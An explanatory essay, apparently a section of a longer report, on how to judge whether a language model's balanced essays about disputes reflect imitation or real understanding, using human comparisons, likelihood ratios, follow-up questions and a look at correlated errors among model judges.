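A researcher could collect essays known to be imitations by asking people to read balanced essays on other disputes, then write one about an invented dispute. The writers would get a list of words from the invented dispute but wouldn't learn who holds which position. However, a language model that imitates may make different mistakes than people do when they imitate.

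### Writers with tested knowledge

We can roughly estimate the ratio's denominator from people who know a dispute well, if their knowledge has been tested. In *The Ideological Turing Test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) turned Caplan's idea into an experiment on veganism, Covid-19 vaccines and Brexit. Six hundred people, 100 from each side of each topic, each wrote three reasons for their own position and three that someone on the other side might give. Another 1,200 people rated how strongly they agreed with the reasons, without knowing who had written them. A reason written for the other side passed if people on that side agreed with it at least as much as with the average reason from their own side.

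Between 54 and 71 percent of these reasons passed, depending on the topic and the side. The test was sometimes easy because non-vegans gave their own side's reasons an average of only 4.49 out of 7, which Brand and colleagues rounded to 4, or "neither agree nor disagree." A vegan's reason against veganism could therefore pass even if non-vegans were indifferent to it. When the researchers required agreement, the vegans' pass rate fell from 71 to 32 percent.

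Researchers can't use these figures directly in the denominator, because a reason that failed was not necessarily misattributed. The threshold was an average, so some genuine reasons would also fall below it. The study is still useful for choosing writers. People who said they often researched the topic, or often discussed it with opponents, were no more likely to pass, so a researcher who wants informed writers has to test them rather than rely on their own reports.

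Other experiments differ on how well people can imitate their opponents. In *Both Democrats and Republicans Can Pass the Ideological Turing Test*, members of each American party wrote 100-word statements explaining why they belonged to one party or the other, and both groups could convincingly imitate their opponents. The economics website Econlib describes a 1972 study in which students for and against the Vietnam War wrote statements for both sides. Each side rejected statements of its own position more often when opponents had written them. The human rate of misattribution probably depends on the dispute and on what the writers have to produce.

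The comparison also has to be fair. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes studies in which people received instructions, practice and attention checks while the models answered without any preparation. Brand and colleagues excluded participants who failed both attention checks or wrote nonsense. If a researcher removed careless human essays but kept every essay by a model, the human error rate would look too low and the models' errors would seem more revealing than they are.

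### Human-like mistakes without the matching abilities

Even if a model makes the same mistakes as informed people, and about as often, a recent set of experiments gives reason for caution in concluding that it understands the dispute as they do.

Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CogArena*, had AI models complete ten psychology experiments in a web browser, as online volunteers do. They looked for patterns that people reliably show in these experiments and labeled each one a capacity or a bias. A capacity is a pattern that good performance also requires. In a foraging game, for example, a player who wants the most reward should stay longer in each patch when the next one is harder to reach. A bias is either a departure from the best performance or a preference that no standard of performance can show to be right or wrong, such as sparing the young in a moral dilemma.

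The models reproduced the biases in 66 percent of the cases where the researchers could test for them, but the capacities in only 31 percent. Leaving out patterns in response times, which depend partly on the speed of the software, raised the figure for capacities to 36 percent. The models preferred to save more people in every session that could test this, but they did not stay longer in a patch when travel was harder in any of 32 sessions.

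A model can share people's preferences and quirks without the abilities that usually accompany them. If a model stereotypes landlords the way many voters do, that is poor evidence that it knows what else those voters know about landlords, because it could have learned the stereotype directly from its training text.

The evidence is limited. All four models were among their developers' cheaper ones, all used the same browser software, and no people have completed these versions of the experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model, did better on the patterns overall, but it attempted each experiment only once. None of the experiments involved describing a dispute, so the 66 and 31 percent figures are not estimates for balanced essays.

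### One model on different topics

Another substitute for the labeled sets is to compare a model with itself. A researcher could ask a model attribution questions about 80 disputes, such as which camp would make a new argument, and then have it write an essay on each dispute in a fresh conversation. If misattributed arguments appeared in 30 percent of the essays on disputes where the model failed the questions and in 10 percent of those where it passed, the estimated ratio would be 3.

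The potemkin study similarly sorted its cases by whether a model had defined a concept correctly. In stricter versions, Mancoridis and colleagues considered a model's other answers only if it had both defined the concept and classified several examples correctly. Asking several attribution questions about each dispute would likewise make it harder for a model to pass by luck.

This design keeps the model's training and writing habits the same in both groups. If the model uses one outline for every essay, the outline will be equally common in both groups, and the estimated ratio will correctly be 1. But the model will tend to fail on obscure disputes and pass on famous ones, and it may invent more names for the obscure disputes simply because its training data covers them less. The researcher should therefore compare topics that are about equally well known.

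Some topics will also end up in the wrong group. If a quarter of the topics in each group belong in the other, true rates of 30 and 10 percent will appear as 25 and 15 percent, which lowers the ratio from 3 to about 1.7. Even correct sorting shows only what the model can do, and a model that passes every attribution question may still write the essay from habit, without using what it knows.

### A reasoned ranking

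The table ranks the patterns by argument, since there are no measured ratios. It starts with the pattern that is probably the best evidence of imitation.

| Rank | Pattern | Main rival cause | Human comparison | What strengthens it as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Misattribution | A false but consistent picture of a camp | Partisans often exaggerate their opponents' views | The essay contradicts itself about a well-known camp |
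| 2 | Fabrication | The model knows the argument but not who made it | Authors rarely invented sources before language models, but often cited the wrong ones | The position is invented too, or the prompt listed everybody involved |
| 3 | Two-sided reduction | The wording of the question or a length limit | Teachers and editors often simplify disputes this way | A merged camp holds beliefs that conflict |
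| 4 | Equal space for unequal evidence | Instructions or training that reward balance | Reporters who know the evidence also do it | Specialists largely agree, nobody asked for balance, and the verdict is even too |
| 5 | Fixed outline | A form that users request or developers reward | Schools and exams teach fixed forms | The outline does not suit the topic |

Misattribution comes first because it concerns who holds which position and why, which is where the two explanations differ. Users also rarely ask for misattributed arguments, whereas they often ask for two sides or equal space.

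Fabrication ranks second because users seldom ask for invented proponents either. It ranks below misattribution because a model can get the reasons for a view right without knowing the name of anyone who holds it.

Two-sided reduction ranks third because the question or the word limit explains so many cases of it. This is the most debatable placement. If the table counted only essays that merge camps with conflicting beliefs, two-sided reduction would rank above fabrication, because those essays get the reasons wrong.

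Equal space ranks fourth because developers train for something close to it. Anthropic writes in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) that it wants its model to treat opposing political views with "equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis." However, it asks for multiple perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking, so its policy does not explain equal space on a settled scientific question.

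The fixed outline ranks last because it depends least on the dispute. A model could get every camp and every reason right and still use the same outline.

The table ranks the ordinary form of each pattern, so individual cases can differ. Misattribution ranks above incoherent merger, for example, but an incoherent merger of two famous camps is better evidence of imitation than a wrong guess about a party with a few hundred members.

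### Combining the patterns

Suppose an essay gives unequal evidence equal space, reduces several camps to two and misattributes an argument. Let the likelihood ratios for these faults be 1.2, 2 and 3, which are invented numbers. If the reader starts with even odds and the patterns are independent, the ratios multiply:

1 × 1.2 × 2 × 3 = 7.2

Odds of 7.2 to 1 in favor of imitation are a probability of 7.2 ÷ 8.2, or 88 percent.

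The faults are independent if, within the imitated essays and within the modeled essays, having one doesn't make another more likely. Two-sided reduction and misattribution often won't be independent, because a single confusion can cause both. An essay that merges the two groups of rent control critics may also credit the warning about construction to people who only care that landlord and tenant settle the price themselves.

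Suppose two-sided reduction appears in 40 percent of imitated essays and 20 percent of modeled ones, and misattribution appears in 30 and 10 percent. If the two faults are independent within each group, both appear in 12 percent of imitated essays and 2 percent of modeled ones, a ratio of 6. But if every misattribution comes from merging camps, every essay with a misattribution also has a two-sided reduction. Both faults then appear in 30 and 10 percent of essays, and the ratio is 3, the same as for misattribution alone, so also finding the reduction adds no evidence.

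In that case the reader should count only the 3:

1 × 1.2 × 3 = 3.6

The probability of imitation is then 3.6 ÷ 4.6, or 78 percent. In real essays the overlap would probably be partial, and measuring it would require the same labeled sets, which nobody has. When several faults could easily share a cause, a cautious reader can count only the strongest one, though this may understate the evidence.

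An essay with none of these faults is weaker evidence, this time against imitation. If equal space appears in 60 percent of imitated essays and 50 percent of modeled ones, the ratios for the absence of the three faults are 40 ÷ 50 (0.8), 60 ÷ 80 (0.75) and 70 ÷ 90 (0.78). Their product, about 0.47, lowers the probability of imitation from 50 to 32 percent. If misattribution comes only from merging camps, the probability falls only to about 38 percent.

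The absence of a rare fault is very weak evidence. Suppose an invented proponent appears in 3 percent of imitated essays and 1 percent of modeled ones. Finding one gives a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of imitation, but not finding one gives a ratio of 97 ÷ 99, or 0.98. A reader who thought imitation was 50 percent likely would lower that only to 49.5 percent after not finding one.

### Questions to ask after the essay

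Asking the language model follow-up questions can help a reader distinguish between two causes of an error: a slip, where the model has a sound picture of the dispute but the essay falls short of it, and a missing model, where it has no such picture.

One question is about the state of the evidence. For the rent control essay, a tester could ask what studies have found about rent caps and construction, and how sure the researchers are. If the model treated every claim alike in the essay but then describes the research accurately, the essay probably reflected a habit or an instruction. A wrong answer shows that the model lacks a fact. This question is the least useful for telling imitation from understanding, because a model can repeat a summary of the research without knowing who disagrees about it.

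Asking the model who would object to a changed policy is more revealing. Suppose the city offers to pay landlords the difference between the capped rent and the market rent. People who oppose the cap because builders would build less should mostly drop their objection, since builders would earn as much as before. People who think landlords and tenants should settle the rent themselves should keep theirs. Some taxpayers who had no opinion on the cap may now oppose it. An answer that separates these groups is evidence that the model has modeled the disagreement, while one that repeats the original list of critics is evidence of imitation.

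The researcher can also ask the model what would change each camp's mind. Figures from cities where construction did not fall after a rent cap might persuade people who worry that a cap will reduce building. The figures would not persuade someone who objects to the city setting prices at all. That person would need a different view of what owners and tenants owe each other. If the model answers "more research" for both camps, it has missed the difference in their reasons.

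The most thorough test is to change one fact in the prompt and see which parts of the essay change. If the prompt adds that the city is on an island with no land left to build on, the warning about construction should shrink or disappear, and the ending should no longer weigh stability against supply in the same way. The warning about maintenance and the case for protecting tenants should stay.

The researcher should decide in advance which passages depend on the fact. Suppose four out of ten do. A model that changes three of those four and one of the other six has changed 75 percent of the passages that should change and 17 percent of those that shouldn't. A model that rewrites everything scores 100 percent on both measures, and one that changes nothing scores 0, so only a gap between the two figures shows that the model has worked out what the fact affects.

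Some passages will change even if the prompt doesn't, because models rarely write the same essay twice. The researcher should therefore generate several essays from each version of the prompt. Fernandez and colleagues found that 60 of 139 combinations of model and pattern passed in some sessions and failed in others, so a single attempt can be misleading.

The results are most informative together. If the model answers all the questions well, the fault in the essay was probably a slip. If it describes the evidence correctly but can't predict who would object, it knows about rent control but not the sides in the debate. If it handles rent control well but fails on the two villages and their footbridge, it may have learned its answers from texts about rent control and may be unable to work out new ones.

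A model may fail a follow-up question even if it has a picture of the dispute. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives the example of a child who fails a test about other people's beliefs because she doesn't understand the wording of the question. Similarly, language models often get sums with large numbers wrong partly because their software groups digits into chunks before the model processes them. Voudouris and colleagues report that performance greatly improves when researchers reduce this problem. Researchers should reword a failed question and allow a longer answer. If the model still fails, it becomes more likely that it has no picture of the dispute.

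### When a follow-up prompts more imitation

A model that imitated the essay could also imitate answers to questions about it, because interviews, debate guides and exam papers contain plenty of sentences about who would object to a policy and why.

Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) raise a similar concern about tests of character in *Machine Psychometrics*: a model may imitate humility or caution without any stable tendency toward either, for example by writing "I may be wrong" while its confidence is badly matched to its accuracy. They work for an AI company and their paper is mainly a proposal, but the point is plausible. In the same way, a model asked what would change a camp's mind may write an open-minded paragraph because such questions usually get one.

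Researchers can make this harder by choosing questions where the stock answer is wrong, such as the one about payments to landlords, where the obvious reply, "landlords would object," is a poor one. They can include changes that nobody in the dispute would care about, such as a new name for the housing department, and see whether the model invents objectors. They can also use made-up disputes in which the camps' reasons don't match the usual stereotypes.

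The objection gets weaker as the model passes more of these tests. If a model correctly predicts who will object to each of many unfamiliar proposals, it is hard to see what else it would have to do to track the dispute.

However, good answers to follow-up questions don't show how the model wrote the original essay. The model may have worked out the camps' reasons only when the researcher asked about them, in which case the essay could still have come from imitation.

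### Errors by the people and models who judge

All these methods need a judge to decide whether an essay contains a given fault, and even random mistakes by the judge make a pattern look less informative. Suppose misattribution occurs in 30 percent of imitated essays and 10 percent of modeled ones. The judge detects 80 percent of the real cases but also wrongly reports misattribution in 10 percent of the essays without it. The judge will then report it in 31 percent of the imitated essays (24 percent correctly and 7 percent wrongly) and 17 percent of the modeled ones, so the ratio between the two rates falls from 3 to about 1.8.

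One way to check judges is to see how often they agree. When Anthropic tested models for political even-handedness, its main grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, agreed with GPT-5 on 92 percent of cases and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94 percent. Human graders in a similar test agreed on 85 percent. Anthropic correctly concludes that the models were more consistent than people, but judges can also agree because they share a mistake. If two models both wrongly treat the tenants' union as opposing the rent cap, they will both mark an essay with this mistake as correct.

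*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used one model's answers to test questions as the answer key for grading other models. The grading model scored weaker models too high, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. Models from its own developer or family tended to benefit most.

Models may also judge their own writing differently. In the study of scientific citations, a model rated its own replacement sentences as more supportive than an outside model did. Liu and colleagues had three people label sentences, and they also found that the models wrote too few critical citations. Human checks are especially valuable when the judging model is likely to share the fault being checked.

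Adding more model judges helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. The number of independent judges that a panel is worth is roughly:

effective judges = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

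Here *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are identical. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. The nine models agreed unanimously on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 90.9 percent of those. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right 99.99 percent of the time when unanimous. Kohli also found that human annotators' errors were more independent than the models'.

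Better models still make the same errors as each other. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two answers was better. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time on the main test, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. A separate panel had ten judges, which were five smaller models with two kinds of prompt each. In up to 28 percent of all comparisons, treating every vote from this panel as a separate observation made one system look significantly better than the other, while a sounder test found no significant difference. A researcher who has ten models judge 100 essays therefore has evidence from 100 essays, not 1,000 separate observations.

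Checking sources is also hard for model judges. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, altered about 60 percent of the claims in a long report and asked eight models to judge its citations. One claim described a Taylor series as a finite sum and cited a textbook that defines it as an infinite sum, so the source was relevant but contradicted the claim. The models' judgments of whether a source supported a claim scored 0.58 to 0.70 against the final labels, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

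Six models helped produce those labels, and a human reviewer settled the 378 decisions on which they disagreed. On these hard cases, the six models matched the reviewer 43 to 67 percent of the time on whether the source supported the claim, and 38 to 85 percent of the time on whether it was relevant. One reviewer can be wrong, so some of the disagreement may not be model error. Leung and colleagues also found that judges with similar overall scores could differ in how lenient they were. A lenient judge would miss many real sources that don't contain the claim, while a strict one would wrongly flag sources that do.

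Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure the judges' accuracy and identify the mistakes they share. They also found that adding five smaller open models to six leading ones made the panel equivalent to 3.83 independent judges, up from 1.88, because the two groups tended to make different mistakes. For balanced essays, the trusted examples could be texts that members of every camp have checked. The tenants' union could confirm which arguments are its own, and a judge whose answers differed from the union's would be unsuitable for counting misattributions.
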